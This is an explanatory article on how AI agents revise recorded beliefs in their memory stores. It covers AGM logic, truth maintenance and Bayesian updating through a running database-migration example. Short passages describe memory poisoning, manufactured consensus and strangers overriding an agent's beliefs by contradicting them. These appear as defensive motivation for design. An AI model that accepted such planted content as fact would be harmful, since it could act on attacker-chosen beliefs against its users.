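# Belief revision in AI agents: updating recorded beliefs and keeping an auditable history

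## What a recorded belief is and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a terminal, a browser or an email account, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The first agents forgot everything when a task ended. Many now keep notes between tasks and act on them weeks or months later. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, keeps notes by default for individual subscribers to its paid plans, according to *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also keeps them by default, according to *How Claude remembers your project*.

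An agent's notes go out of date, and some are wrong from the start. Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information arrives, and logicians had worked on it for decades before language models existed. When an agent records its beliefs in notes, someone may also need to find out later what it changed and why.

### Three places where an agent has information

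An agent can hold information in its model's weights, its context window or its memory store, and correcting a mistake works differently in each.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A model trained on thousands of software projects may have learned that web applications often use PostgreSQL, a popular database, but no single entry in the model holds that fact. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, says that information inside the model is harder to inspect and edit. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that an operator cannot delete a fact from a weight matrix the way one deletes a row from a table. Researchers in a separate field, model editing, try to change such facts directly. *BeliefShift* (2026) cites an argument that their methods still lack consistency (related facts change along with the edited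 one) and locality (unrelated facts stay the same).

The context window is the text that the model processes at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or tool output. This text is gone when the session ends. Developers have made context windows far longer, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that notes are still necessary because a longer window provides no storage across sessions, no selective search through months of history, and no control over deletion or access.

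The memory store is a database, a graph or a set of files that the agent keeps outside the model between sessions. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) makes the same three-way division, calling the parts parametric memory, working memory and explicit external memory. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) notes that memory and models have different lifetimes, so an operator can replace the model and keep the store, including its errors. *Magnolia* (2026), a paper on an agent for computational chemistry, describes an advantage of this separation: correcting the store repairs later behaviour without any change to the model.

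A memory store also differs from the reference library that many chatbots search before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). People curate the library, whereas the agent fills the store from its own experience. Ding and colleagues list three consequences: untrusted text can enter through the agent's own notes, recorded facts become outdated, and deleting a record requires deleting every copy derived from it.

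Revising an agent's recorded beliefs means changing the memory store. The context window also matters, because the text in it when the agent takes a note determines what the note contains. A belief may not be held only in the memory store, however. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) discusses beliefs spread across explicit memory, retrieved text, summaries and model parameters all at once, and leaves open how an agent should revise them.

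### One cycle of memory

Suppose a coding agent is working on a web application. In January it opens a configuration file to fix a login fault, finds the address of a PostgreSQL server, and saves the note "the project's database is PostgreSQL". The write path is the series of steps from reading the file to saving the note, in which the model extracts a claim, shortens it, perhaps checks it against existing notes, and saves it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) distinguishes the candidate memory write (a proposed note) from its admission (the decision to commit it to the store).

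The agent then adds a second note, "back-ups run with pg_dump". Nobody told it that the project uses pg_dump. It inferred this from the first note, because pg_dump is the standard program for exporting a PostgreSQL database.

In March a developer asks for a nightly backup. The software searches the store and puts the matching notes in the context window, the model writes a script that calls pg_dump, and the agent installs the script. The agent has now completed one cycle of reading, writing, retrieving and acting.

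Real products vary this pattern. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a note with four fields: a subject, a fact, citations to specific lines of code, and a reason for keeping it. When a later session begins, the software puts the project's most recent notes into the prompt. The prompt also includes an instruction to check the cited lines before relying on a note, and to store a corrected version if the code contradicts it. Claude Code keeps its notes as plain text files and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file at the start of a session. A correction past that limit has no effect at the start, though the entry it corrects may well be loaded. Ding and colleagues extend the cycle past the action to include updating, forgetting, auditing and rolling back, which should follow once the action's consequences are known.

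An agent can lose information when it records a belief. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees repeated timeouts from an online service and stores "API X failed". The note leaves out the possibility of a passing fault, such as a temporary limit on requests, so a later session has no reason to try again. Such errors matter because agents act on their notes. *SafeCommit* (2026) describes an agent that has permission to delete files in a workspace and an old memory that points to a directory that is now shared. The permission is valid and the memory was once correct, but deleting the files would still harm other people.

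Now suppose that in June someone posts in the project's chat that the project has moved to MongoDB, a different kind of database with its own backup tool. The agent reads the message, and two notes in its store may need to change.

### Why "belief"

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these notes beliefs rather than records because recording an observation and committing a belief are separate events. If a system merges them, every later user of the store will treat anything that gets through the write path as true. For example, an agent can safely record the observation that someone posted a message about MongoDB, whether or not the message is right. The claim that the project uses MongoDB is a belief, in the sense that the agent will write scripts based on it.

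In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues at the University of Liverpool define a belief as an evidence-based commitment that a system stores, updates, queries and lets influence later action. They use the term as an engineering abstraction and explicitly do not attribute human-like beliefs to language models. This usage is older than language models. Designers of belief-desire-intention agents, a long-established type of software agent, used "beliefs" to mean the agent's information about the world. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes newer versions that keep those beliefs as text for a language model to update.

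Here, a "recorded belief" is a claim that an agent has stored outside the model's weights and may act on later. Usage varies across papers. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses "memory" for what the agent has seen and "belief" for what remains possible about the things it has not seen. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) treats long-term memory as a data-management problem, but one in which correctness is a property of the whole sequence of states rather than of single records. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) objects to treating memory as storage at all, arguing that this lets contradictory records accumulate with no principled way to resolve them. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, since both sides want a definite relation between old and new statements.

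### Three failures

If the message about MongoDB is true, the agent should add the new belief and mark the old one as superseded, which means the store keeps it but no longer returns it as current. The agent should also recheck the note about pg_dump, which it may have to retract, meaning withdraw even if it has no replacement yet.

Small differences in the message would call for different changes. "We moved in May" means the PostgreSQL note was true until then. "It was never PostgreSQL, that file came with a template" means the note was never true. "We are on MongoDB this week for a test" should not change the general belief; StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), has a separate class for such temporary exceptions. A developer might also ask the agent to stop using what it knows about the servers. *HabitusMem* (2026) notes that such a request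 restricts the use of a claim without making it false.

**The agent misses a real change.** The project has moved off PostgreSQL, but the agent keeps writing scripts for it. Its old note is now a stale belief, one that was true when written. This can happen even when the update reached the store. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* shows a store that holds both "Deadline: March 15" and "Deadline UPDATED: April 20", with nothing to give the later entry precedence. Search can make the problem worse. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a runner who stated a best five-kilometre time of 27:12 as a plain fact, then later mentioned in passing having beaten 25:50. A search for the best time returns the older statement because it matches the question better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, make the general point that a stale memory may remain highly relevant to the query and so keep being retrieved.

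A stale belief also doesn't look faulty on inspection. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) treats staleness as a relation between a memory's content and the current record of its source. The note's link to its origin stays correct, because the agent did find PostgreSQL in that file in January. Some designers therefore put a time limit on every note. In announcing the preview of Copilot's memory, GitHub (2026) cited stale information as the reason memories expire after 28 days. A time limit caps how long a stale note lasts, but it also removes true notes that the agent has not renewed.

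**The agent accepts a false change.** A message reporting a change may be a joke, a plan that nobody carried out, or a remark about another project. The agent may also have read an experimental branch of the code that the team never merged. An attacker may even have written the message; planting false or harmful content in an agent's store is known as memory poisoning. Text that was true when written can also cause a false change if the agent reads it late. Suppose the agent correctly changes its record of the project's database to MongoDB in June, then reads an old set-up guide in July and changes the record back. Under the last-write-wins rule, the newest statement always replaces the older one, and an agent can easily treat the statement it read last as the newest.

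A store that accepts every new statement will miss few true changes but accept many false ones, while a store that requires proof will tend to accept fewer false changes but miss more true ones. True and false statements enter through the same write path and may be worded identically. In many systems, a language model decides whether a new statement should change the store. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) describes two widely used examples. When a new fact reaches Mem0, a model chooses between adding an entry, changing an old one and removing one. Zep retires a stored relation if a model finds that it conflicts with newer information.

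**The agent updates a belief but not what it derived from it.** The store now correctly lists MongoDB as the database, but it still contains "back-ups run with pg_dump". If the team has switched off the old PostgreSQL server, the nightly script fails and somebody notices. It is much worse if the old server is still running, because the script then succeeds every night and saves data that nobody uses any more.

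Ding and colleagues observe that systems treat an update as a local edit, so a corrected fact can coexist with outdated conclusions drawn from the old version. These dependents are hard to find by searching for similar text. A note about PostgreSQL date formats in another project resembles the superseded belief but is still true, while the note on back-ups, which does depend on that belief, may not contain the word PostgreSQL. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, and the agent needs to recheck its restaurant suggestions and commuting assumptions. They add that the Sydney entry is still useful as history, since the user may later ask where they lived last year. Dependents can also be actions, some of which can't be undone by changing the store. *MemTX* gives the examples of a refund, a booking and an email.

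### What an auditor asks

Anyone checking a change to an agent's beliefs, whether before it takes effect or after something has gone wrong, needs to know what changed, on what evidence, from which source, and what else depended on the changed belief. The Liverpool group's list is nearly the same, but its last question is whether the update should persist or spread. The group argues that users of current multi-agent systems cannot consistently answer such questions because the systems lack a reliable trail from a claim back to its evidence and to whatever caused the change.

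To show what changed, a store must keep the old value. *LEDGER* (2026) points out that overwriting a memory in place destroys the value needed to answer questions about an earlier date. Overwriting also leaves nothing to restore if the message about MongoDB turns out to be a joke. A revision history avoids both problems by keeping an ordered record of what each belief was, when it changed and on what evidence. It can be, for example, a log file or a database that keeps old versions.

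Evidence is the text or observation that supports the new belief, such as GitHub's cited lines of code. A note's citations may cover only part of the history that supports it, so *Memory Is a Derivation* distinguishes a memory without support from a valid one with incomplete citations. It also does not count earlier memories as independent evidence for claims from the same history. In the example, the agent must not treat its note on pg_dump as confirmation that the database is PostgreSQL, because it inferred the note from that belief.

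The same sentence about MongoDB deserves more weight when it comes from the lead developer than from a comment on an outside web page, so the source of a belief is a separate question. Answering it requires provenance, a record of where the belief came from, through which channel, when, and what steps transformed it. Some designs also attach a number between 0 and 1 for source reliability, the likelihood that a statement from that source is true. Counting the messages that repeat a claim is no substitute for checking their sources. The Liverpool group warns of manufactured consensus, in which a coordinated group repeats one claim through many accounts until it looks like independent agreement.

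Answering the question about dependents requires a derivation graph, a record of which beliefs, summaries and actions came from which earlier beliefs. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the source, object, version and reason for every claim, because a changed premise can affect claims and plans in other projects too. *MemTX* acknowledges that, with any such graph, later repairs will miss derivations that nobody recorded. The agent in the example would have had to record in January that its note on back-ups was based on its note about the database.

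There are several kinds of evidence on how well agents manage all this. Theorists in logic and probability work out what a revision rule implies for any system that applies it. Experimenters test models and memory systems, with and without an attacker, and some designers use a program to check the possible states of a memory design for violations. For products in use, the evidence comes from the makers' own documents and outsiders' observations. Most of the experiments are reported in 2026 preprints and use synthetic tasks, so their figures are probably a better guide to which designs fail, and how, than to how often agents fail in ordinary work.

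## Logical theories of belief change

The message about MongoDB contradicts what the agent already believes, so the agent cannot simply add it to the store. Philosophers began to study this kind of change closely in the 1970s, and most of the work since 1985 builds on the AGM model, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Their 1985 paper, *On the logic of theory change*, examined how to remove a statement from a theory and how to introduce a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces the field to computer scientists who needed procedures for updating databases and philosophers who asked what makes a change of belief rational.

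### Belief sets and three kinds of change

A belief set, written K, is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all logical consequences of K. No person or program has worked out every consequence of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as what someone is committed to believing.

Suppose the coding agent believes that the project uses PostgreSQL, that it uses only one database, and that PostgreSQL projects run their back-ups with pg_dump. The agent is then committed to believing that the project runs its back-ups with pg_dump and does not use MongoDB, even if it has written down neither belief.

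AGM has three operations on belief sets. Expansion, K+p, adds a sentence p and removes nothing, so K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K÷p, removes p and adds nothing, which is what a memory system does when it retracts a belief. Revision, K∗p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent. If the agent merely expanded its beliefs with "the project uses MongoDB", it would hold a contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. It therefore needs revision, which AGM builds from the other two operations by the Levi identity:

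K∗p = (K÷¬p) + p

In the example, the agent withdraws "the project does not use MongoDB" and then adds "the project uses MongoDB".

These operations take a belief set and a sentence and return a new belief set. They don't represent time or keep a copy of the old set, so a revision history has to come from outside the theory. Without time, they also don't distinguish learning more about the world from learning that the world has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she hears that there is a book on the table, she should conclude that there is no magazine, but she should not conclude this if she hears that someone has since put a book there.

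Theorists often reserve the word "update" for changes in the world. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed in 1992 attaching a time to each sentence. "PostgreSQL in January" and "MongoDB in June" are then compatible, and the agent can keep both. But if a developer says that the configuration file came with a template, the January belief was wrong and the agent has to revise it.

### The postulates for revision

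Gärdenfors formulated eight conditions, or postulates, that any rational revision should meet. Six are basic and two are supplementary, called superexpansion and subexpansion.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The result contains the new information. |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | The result contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new information together. |
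| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If the new information contradicts nothing, the agent adds it and removes nothing. |
| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is consistent | The result has no contradictions unless the new information is itself contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If p↔q ∈ Cn(∅), then K∗p = K∗q | Logically equivalent statements lead to the same result. |
| Superexpansion | K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q | Revising by p and q together yields nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. |
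| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ Cn(K∗p), then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p∧q) | If q is compatible with the result of revising by p, revising by both together yields at least as much as revising by p and then adding q. |

A message that back-ups should start at 2 a.m. contradicts nothing in the store, so vacuity requires the agent to keep all its notes and add this one. Inclusion forbids it from also recording a guess about why the team chose that hour. The message about MongoDB does contradict the store, so success requires the agent to add the new belief, and consistency requires it to remove something that conflicts with that belief. Inclusion places no limit on this case, because expanding the store with a sentence that contradicts it yields every sentence. The supplementary postulates make the result the same whether the agent learns about MongoDB and the 2 a.m. start in one message or learns about MongoDB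 first.

The postulates are meant to express the idea that a reasoner should give up as little as possible, but they do not guarantee it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a reasoner could respond to every contradiction by discarding all its old beliefs and keeping only the new sentence and its consequences. An agent that followed this rule would forget the test commands, the deployment steps and the developers' names when it learned about MongoDB, yet it would still satisfy the postulates. Rohit Parikh and others have added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

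The postulates also concern whether beliefs are consistent, not whether they are true. If the message was a joke, an agent that follows the postulates perfectly will end up with consistent but false beliefs about its database.

### Choosing what to give up

*Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) opens with a database of four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. At least one of the four statements is therefore false, but logic alone does not determine which to reject.

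The coding agent has the same problem. "The project uses MongoDB" contradicts "the project uses PostgreSQL" only if the agent also believes that the project uses one database. The agent could therefore keep its belief about PostgreSQL and conclude that the project now uses two databases, which would be right if the team is moving its data gradually.

To describe such choices, AGM considers the largest subsets of the old beliefs that do not imply the sentence to be withdrawn. Here that sentence is "the project does not use MongoDB", and if we consider only the agent's three original beliefs, there are two such subsets. Both contain the rule about pg_dump, along with either the PostgreSQL belief or the single-database belief. A selection function picks the best subsets, and the agent keeps the beliefs they have in common. If the function picks both as equally good, the agent keeps only the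 rule about pg_dump and has no opinion on whether the project still uses PostgreSQL.

Logicians call this method partial meet contraction, and it avoids two extremes. When an agent with a full belief set accepts a sentence that contradicts its beliefs, always selecting exactly one subset leaves it with an opinion on every question its language can express, while always selecting all of them leaves it with only the new sentence and its consequences. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that every contraction satisfying Gärdenfors's postulates for contraction is a partial meet contraction, and the Levi identity gives a matching result for revision.

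This theorem describes mathematical functions. Finding out whether a memory system that relies on a language model behaves like one of them requires tests, such as AGM-Bench, or a proof about the particular design.

The selection function still needs a basis. Gärdenfors proposed epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and planning. A law of nature, for instance, normally ranks above a single observation, because more depends on it. If p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p, the ranking has to satisfy five conditions:

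- **Transitivity:** if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- **Dominance:** if p implies q, then p ≤ q. Giving up q would force the reasoner to give up p as well, so it is cheaper to give up p alone.
- **Conjunctiveness:** either p ≤ (p∧q) or q ≤ (p∧q). A conjunction is as hard to give up as its weaker half.
- **Minimality:** in a consistent belief set, the sentences that the reasoner does not believe are exactly those at the bottom.
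- **Maximality:** only logical truths are at the top.

Under the original rule for using the ranking, an agent that withdraws p keeps a belief q if p ranks strictly below "p or q". Hans Rott studied a simpler rule, under which the agent keeps q if q ranks strictly above p. Gärdenfors reports Rott's proof that both rules lead to the same revisions.

In the example, the agent must withdraw "the project does not use MongoDB". It believes this only because it believes that the project uses PostgreSQL and has a single database, so it holds this belief exactly as firmly as the weaker of those two. If the PostgreSQL belief is weaker, it fails Rott's test and the agent drops it, while the single-database belief passes and the agent keeps it. If the single-database belief is weaker, the agent drops that one instead and concludes that the project has two databases.

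A ranking determines what the agent gives up, and Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that one can also reconstruct the ranking from the agent's contractions. Choosing what to give up is therefore equivalent to ranking beliefs, and the theory leaves the ranking to whoever applies it. A developer might rank notes taken from code above notes taken from chat. But entrenchment only ranks the old beliefs against each other. Under the success postulate, the agent accepts a new message however firmly it held the beliefs that the message contradicts.

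### Stated and derived beliefs

A belief set does not distinguish what someone stated from what merely follows. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but nobody would want to keep the second belief after giving up the first. Sven Ove Hansson and others therefore worked with belief bases, which contain only the beliefs that a reasoner holds independently. All other beliefs follow from the base and disappear when it no longer implies them.

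Two bases can imply the same things and still change differently in response to new information. Suppose one agent has stored "the project uses PostgreSQL" and "back-ups run with pg_dump", and another has stored "the project uses PostgreSQL" and "back-ups run with pg_dump if and only if the project uses PostgreSQL". At the start, both agents believe the same things. When they learn that the project does not use PostgreSQL, the first still believes that back-ups run with pg_dump, while the second concludes that they don't.

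A memory store closely resembles a belief base, since it is a finite collection of entries. But the coding agent saved its inference about pg_dump as a separate note. The base treats that note as an independent belief, so it will remain after the agent removes the belief about PostgreSQL. An agent gets the benefit of belief bases only if it keeps its inferences out of the store or marks them as inferences.

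Bases also let a memory system recover from inconsistency. The only inconsistent belief set is the set of all sentences, so a reasoner who reaches it can no longer distinguish what it believed from what it did not. Inconsistent bases, however, can differ from one another, so an agent could append the note on MongoDB, briefly hold two conflicting notes, and then remove one. Hansson calls this repair consolidation. One method is to find every minimal group of notes that together imply a contradiction and remove at least one note from each group.

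### The dispute over recovery

AGM also has postulates for contraction, and the one that has caused the most argument is recovery:

K ⊆ (K÷p) + p

If a reasoner withdraws p and then adds it back, all the original beliefs should return. Gärdenfors describes this as a way to undo a contraction. The principle seems right for someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds the dollar.

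The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which the recovery postulate seems wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. Later she learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. By recovery, she should again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for this was the novel.

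The coding agent could have the same problem. A developer says that the configuration file came with a template, and the agent withdraws its belief that the project uses a database at all. To satisfy recovery, it has to keep the conditional "if the project uses a database, it uses PostgreSQL". When someone later mentions that there is a database, the agent again believes that the project uses PostgreSQL, based on a file it has already rejected.

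Theorists still disagree about recovery. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* argues against the supposed counterexamples but grants that some of the insight behind them is worth preserving. One possible reply to the counterexamples is that they depend on the reason for the withdrawal (the book was a novel), and a belief set does not contain reasons. However, partial meet contraction on belief bases does not satisfy recovery, and it gives the intuitive answer here. If a base contains only "the project uses PostgreSQL", it loses that sentence when the agent withdraws its belief that the project uses a database, and nothing remains from which to rebuild it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether any plausible contraction on full belief sets can fail to satisfy recovery.

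The dispute over recovery affects retraction more than revision. Gärdenfors shows that a contraction that violates recovery can still produce, through the Levi identity, a revision that satisfies the basic postulates. An agent that may need to reinstate retracted beliefs can undo a mistake more safely by restoring a stored copy of its earlier state than by relying on a rule of inference.

### Repeated revision

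The AGM postulates govern single changes and barely constrain how one revision should relate to the next. Suppose a message in the morning leads the agent to revise its belief about the project's database from PostgreSQL to MongoDB, and in the afternoon the sender admits that the message was a joke. One would expect the agent to return to PostgreSQL. But PostgreSQL is no longer in its belief set, and the postulates allow it to use an entirely new entrenchment ranking for the second revision. The agent could end up with no belief about the database, or even conclude that the project uses MySQL, which nobody has mentioned.

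Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates are too weak because they permit improper responses to a sequence of observations. They proposed four more, in which ⊢ means "implies" and ⊬ means "does not imply":

- **DP1:** if q ⊢ p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q. If the agent hears that the project uses MongoDB, and then that it uses MongoDB 8, the result is the same as if it had heard only the more specific statement.
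- **DP2:** if q ⊢ ¬p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q. If later information contradicts earlier information, the result is the same as if the agent had heard only the later.
- **DP3:** if K∗q ⊢ p, then (K∗p)∗q ⊢ p. If q alone would lead the agent to believe p, then learning p before q must not prevent this.
- **DP4:** if K∗q ⊬ ¬p, then (K∗p)∗q ⊬ ¬p. If q alone would not lead the agent to reject p, then learning p before q must not do so either.

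Under DP2, correcting the joke restores the agent's belief that the project uses PostgreSQL. The correction, "The project does not use MongoDB", contradicts the morning's message, so the agent should end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had heard only the correction. Its original beliefs already included that sentence, so by vacuity the correction alone would not have changed them.

DP2 is also the postulate that has drawn criticism. Suppose the morning's message reported both a move to MongoDB and a new address for the test server. The afternoon's correction concerns only the database, but it contradicts the message as a whole, so under DP2 the agent loses the new address too. This is sensible if the whole message was a joke, but a mistake if the sender got only one detail wrong. DP2 treats both cases the same because neither the beliefs nor the inputs include a record of who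 said what.

An agent that satisfies all four postulates can still forget something it has just learned. Suppose it believes that a project uses PostgreSQL on servers in Frankfurt. On Monday it learns that the project uses MongoDB instead, and on Tuesday it learns that the servers are in Dublin. Under a method called natural revision, Monday's message promotes only the most plausible situation with MongoDB, the one with servers in Frankfurt, and leaves the rest of the ranking alone. Tuesday's message rules out Frankfurt, so the agent falls back on its old ranking, in which PostgreSQL in Dublin was more plausible than MongoDB in Dublin. It therefore returns to believing that the project uses PostgreSQL, although Tuesday's message was only about the servers. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) does not count natural revision as admissible, but uses it as one step of a more careful method.

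There is no agreed solution. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* reports a conflict between the four postulates and Parikh's condition that unrelated beliefs should stay untouched, so a designer may have to choose between two desirable requirements. An earlier version of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates was inconsistent with AGM, and they repaired it by applying revision to a belief state, which includes the ranking, instead of a bare belief set. A memory store that records only the text of its notes has a similar gap. Two agents with identical notes may react differently to the next message, and an auditor who sees only the notes cannot tell why.

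### Truth maintenance

Gärdenfors distinguishes two views of rational belief change. On the coherence view, a reasoner need not remember where its beliefs came from, as long as they fit together. On the foundations view, it should keep track of its justifications and give up any belief that is no longer justified. AGM belief sets belong to the coherence view. Truth maintenance systems, which computer scientists developed separately, implement the foundations view.

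Jon Doyle designed the original truth maintenance system at MIT in his 1978 master's thesis, which he published the following year. McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990) describes it as an independent module that maintains beliefs for a general problem-solving program. The program draws inferences and passes each conclusion to the module with its justification. A justification lists the beliefs that must be "in" (currently accepted) and can also list beliefs that must be "out" (not currently accepted). A belief is "in" as long as at least one of its justifications holds.

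The agent's notes could look like this:

| Belief | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| The project uses PostgreSQL | The configuration file names a PostgreSQL server | The project has moved to another database |
| Back-ups run with pg_dump | The project uses PostgreSQL; pg_dump is the standard tool for PostgreSQL | (none) |

In June the agent accepts that the project has moved. The PostgreSQL belief no longer has a valid justification, so the module marks it "out". The belief about pg_dump depended on it, so the module marks that "out" too. Some current agent memories withdraw dependent beliefs in a similar way.

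The module does not delete anything. If the message turns out to be a joke and the agent withdraws it, both beliefs come back in because their justifications hold again. In the template case, the agent withdraws the evidence from the configuration file instead, and a later remark that the project has a database does not bring PostgreSQL back. Recorded justifications thus let the agent restore a belief only when its support returns. A belief can also have more than one justification. If a developer has separately confirmed that an archive still needs pg_dump, the belief about pg_dump stays in.

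The module must also check for circular support. If the agent cited its note on PostgreSQL as a reason for its note on pg_dump, and vice versa, both could still count as supported after the original evidence was gone.

Doyle's system keeps one set of accepted beliefs at a time. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 keeps track of several at once. It labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Let A be the assumption that the configuration file describes the live project, B the assumption that the June message is true, and C the assumption that the team uses the standard back-up tool for its database. The labels are then:

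| Belief | Label |
|---|---|
| The project uses PostgreSQL | {A} |
| The project uses MongoDB | {B} |
| Back-ups run with pg_dump | {A, C} |
| Back-ups run with mongodump, MongoDB's own tool | {B, C} |

If the project has only one database, A and B cannot both be true. The system records {A, B} as a contradictory combination and removes any set that contains both from every label. The agent can delay deciding whether to believe the message. It can look up what follows from A and what follows from B, and switch between them without recomputing anything. An auditor can use the same labels to find every belief that depends on the message.

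The drawback is the number of possible combinations of assumptions, which is 2ⁿ for n assumptions and more than a million for twenty, though a label lists only the minimal ones.

Both systems, like any derivation graph, miss inferences that nobody recorded. They also accept weak justifications, such as the fact that somebody in a chat made the claim.

### When new information should lose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes success as the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision. Success requires a reasoner to accept every input, including those it has excellent reasons to doubt. This requirement is much harder to defend for an agent that reads web pages, emails and chat messages. If the agent treats each sentence it reads as an input to revision, anyone who can show it a sentence can choose one of its beliefs. The consistency postulate makes this worse, because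 the agent must also discard whatever contradicts that sentence. For example, if the agent believes that only the lead developer may change where back-ups go, a stranger can remove this belief by denying it.

Success also means that when two statements contradict each other, the agent ends up believing the one it read later, as it would under last-write-wins.

A defender of AGM can reply that the objection confuses an observation with its content. On this view, which matches the distinction in *MemTX*, the agent should revise its beliefs only by the fact that someone posted the message. That is a good reply, but the agent still has to decide whether the project uses MongoDB before it writes its next script, and the AGM postulates don't help with that decision.

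Theories of non-prioritised revision drop the rule that new information always wins. The main proposals are:

- **Semi-revision:** the agent adds the new sentence to its belief base and then restores consistency, possibly by removing the sentence it has just added. The newcomer stays only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts.
- **Screened revision:** David Makinson's version of 1997 has a set of core beliefs that are immune to revision. The agent rejects any input that conflicts with them.
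- **Credibility-limited revision:** there is a set C of credible sentences. If p is in C, the agent revises by p as usual. If not, its beliefs stay as they are.
- **Selective revision:** the agent accepts part of the input. It first applies a function f that weakens or trims the sentence, and then revises by f(p).

A related operation, shielded contraction, protects some beliefs from withdrawal. It would apply if the agent received a request to forget a safety rule rather than a statement contradicting the rule.

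With screened revision, the agent can make "only the lead developer may change where back-ups go" a core belief and so reject the stranger's denial. The message about MongoDB conflicts with no core belief, so the agent accepts it whether or not it is true. A longer list of core beliefs would block more false messages, but it could also block true ones. If the project changed its database, an agent with the core belief that the project uses PostgreSQL would reject any message reporting the change.

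Credibility-limited revision seems more flexible, but the set C determines which inputs it accepts. In its basic form, C contains sentences without their sources, so "the project uses MongoDB" is treated the same whether it comes from the lead developer or from a comment on an outside web page. To treat these differently, a designer has to include the source in the input or use a different C for each source. The theory then determines what follows from accepting or rejecting a statement, but someone still has to decide which sources are credible on which subjects.

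All four proposals also require an immediate decision. In 2008, Konieczny and Pino Pérez suggested a more gradual operation called improvement, in which new information makes a sentence more plausible without necessarily making it a belief. The agent might keep its belief about PostgreSQL after one message about MongoDB but change it after several. People respond to repeated reports in a similar way, but the method is vulnerable to the manufactured consensus that the Liverpool group warns of.

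## Updating by probability and source reliability

An improvement operator makes a claim more plausible with each report, but it doesn't specify how much weight each report should get. An agent can determine this by assigning each belief a probability. A message supporting the claim about MongoDB then raises that claim's probability by an amount that depends on the sender's reliability, but the agent doesn't automatically accept it.

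### Bayes' rule for one attribute

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing probabilities in response to evidence. Nous, the memory system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, applies it to one attribute at a time, such as a project's database. The attribute has n possible values, and their probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a source with reliability r reports one of these values. If the reported value is the true one, the chance of getting this report is r. If another value is true, the source has made a mistake, and the formula assumes that it was equally likely to name any of the n−1 wrong values. The likelihoods are therefore:

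- r for the stated value
- (1−r)/(n−1) for each other value

The agent multiplies each value's old probability by its likelihood, then divides the results by their total so they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent gives PostgreSQL a probability of 0.9 and MongoDB 0.1, and a developer with r = 0.8 reports MongoDB. The products are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for MongoDB and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for PostgreSQL. MongoDB's new probability is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, so the agent still favours PostgreSQL. A second, independent report with the same reliability raises MongoDB's probability to 0.64.

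The same calculation is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Here, the odds are the probability that the value is MongoDB divided by the probability that it isn't. With two possible values, each report of MongoDB adds ln(r/(1−r)) to the log-odds. For r = 0.8, this is ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Independent reports of MongoDB | Odds | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 0.10 |
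| 1 | 4 to 9 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | +0.58 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | +1.96 | 0.88 |

Addition also makes it easy to withdraw a report. If the first developer admits to joking, the agent can subtract 1.39 and keep whatever the second developer contributed, but only if it has recorded each contribution. Nous records every update, with the probabilities before and after, the time, and the text of the evidence.

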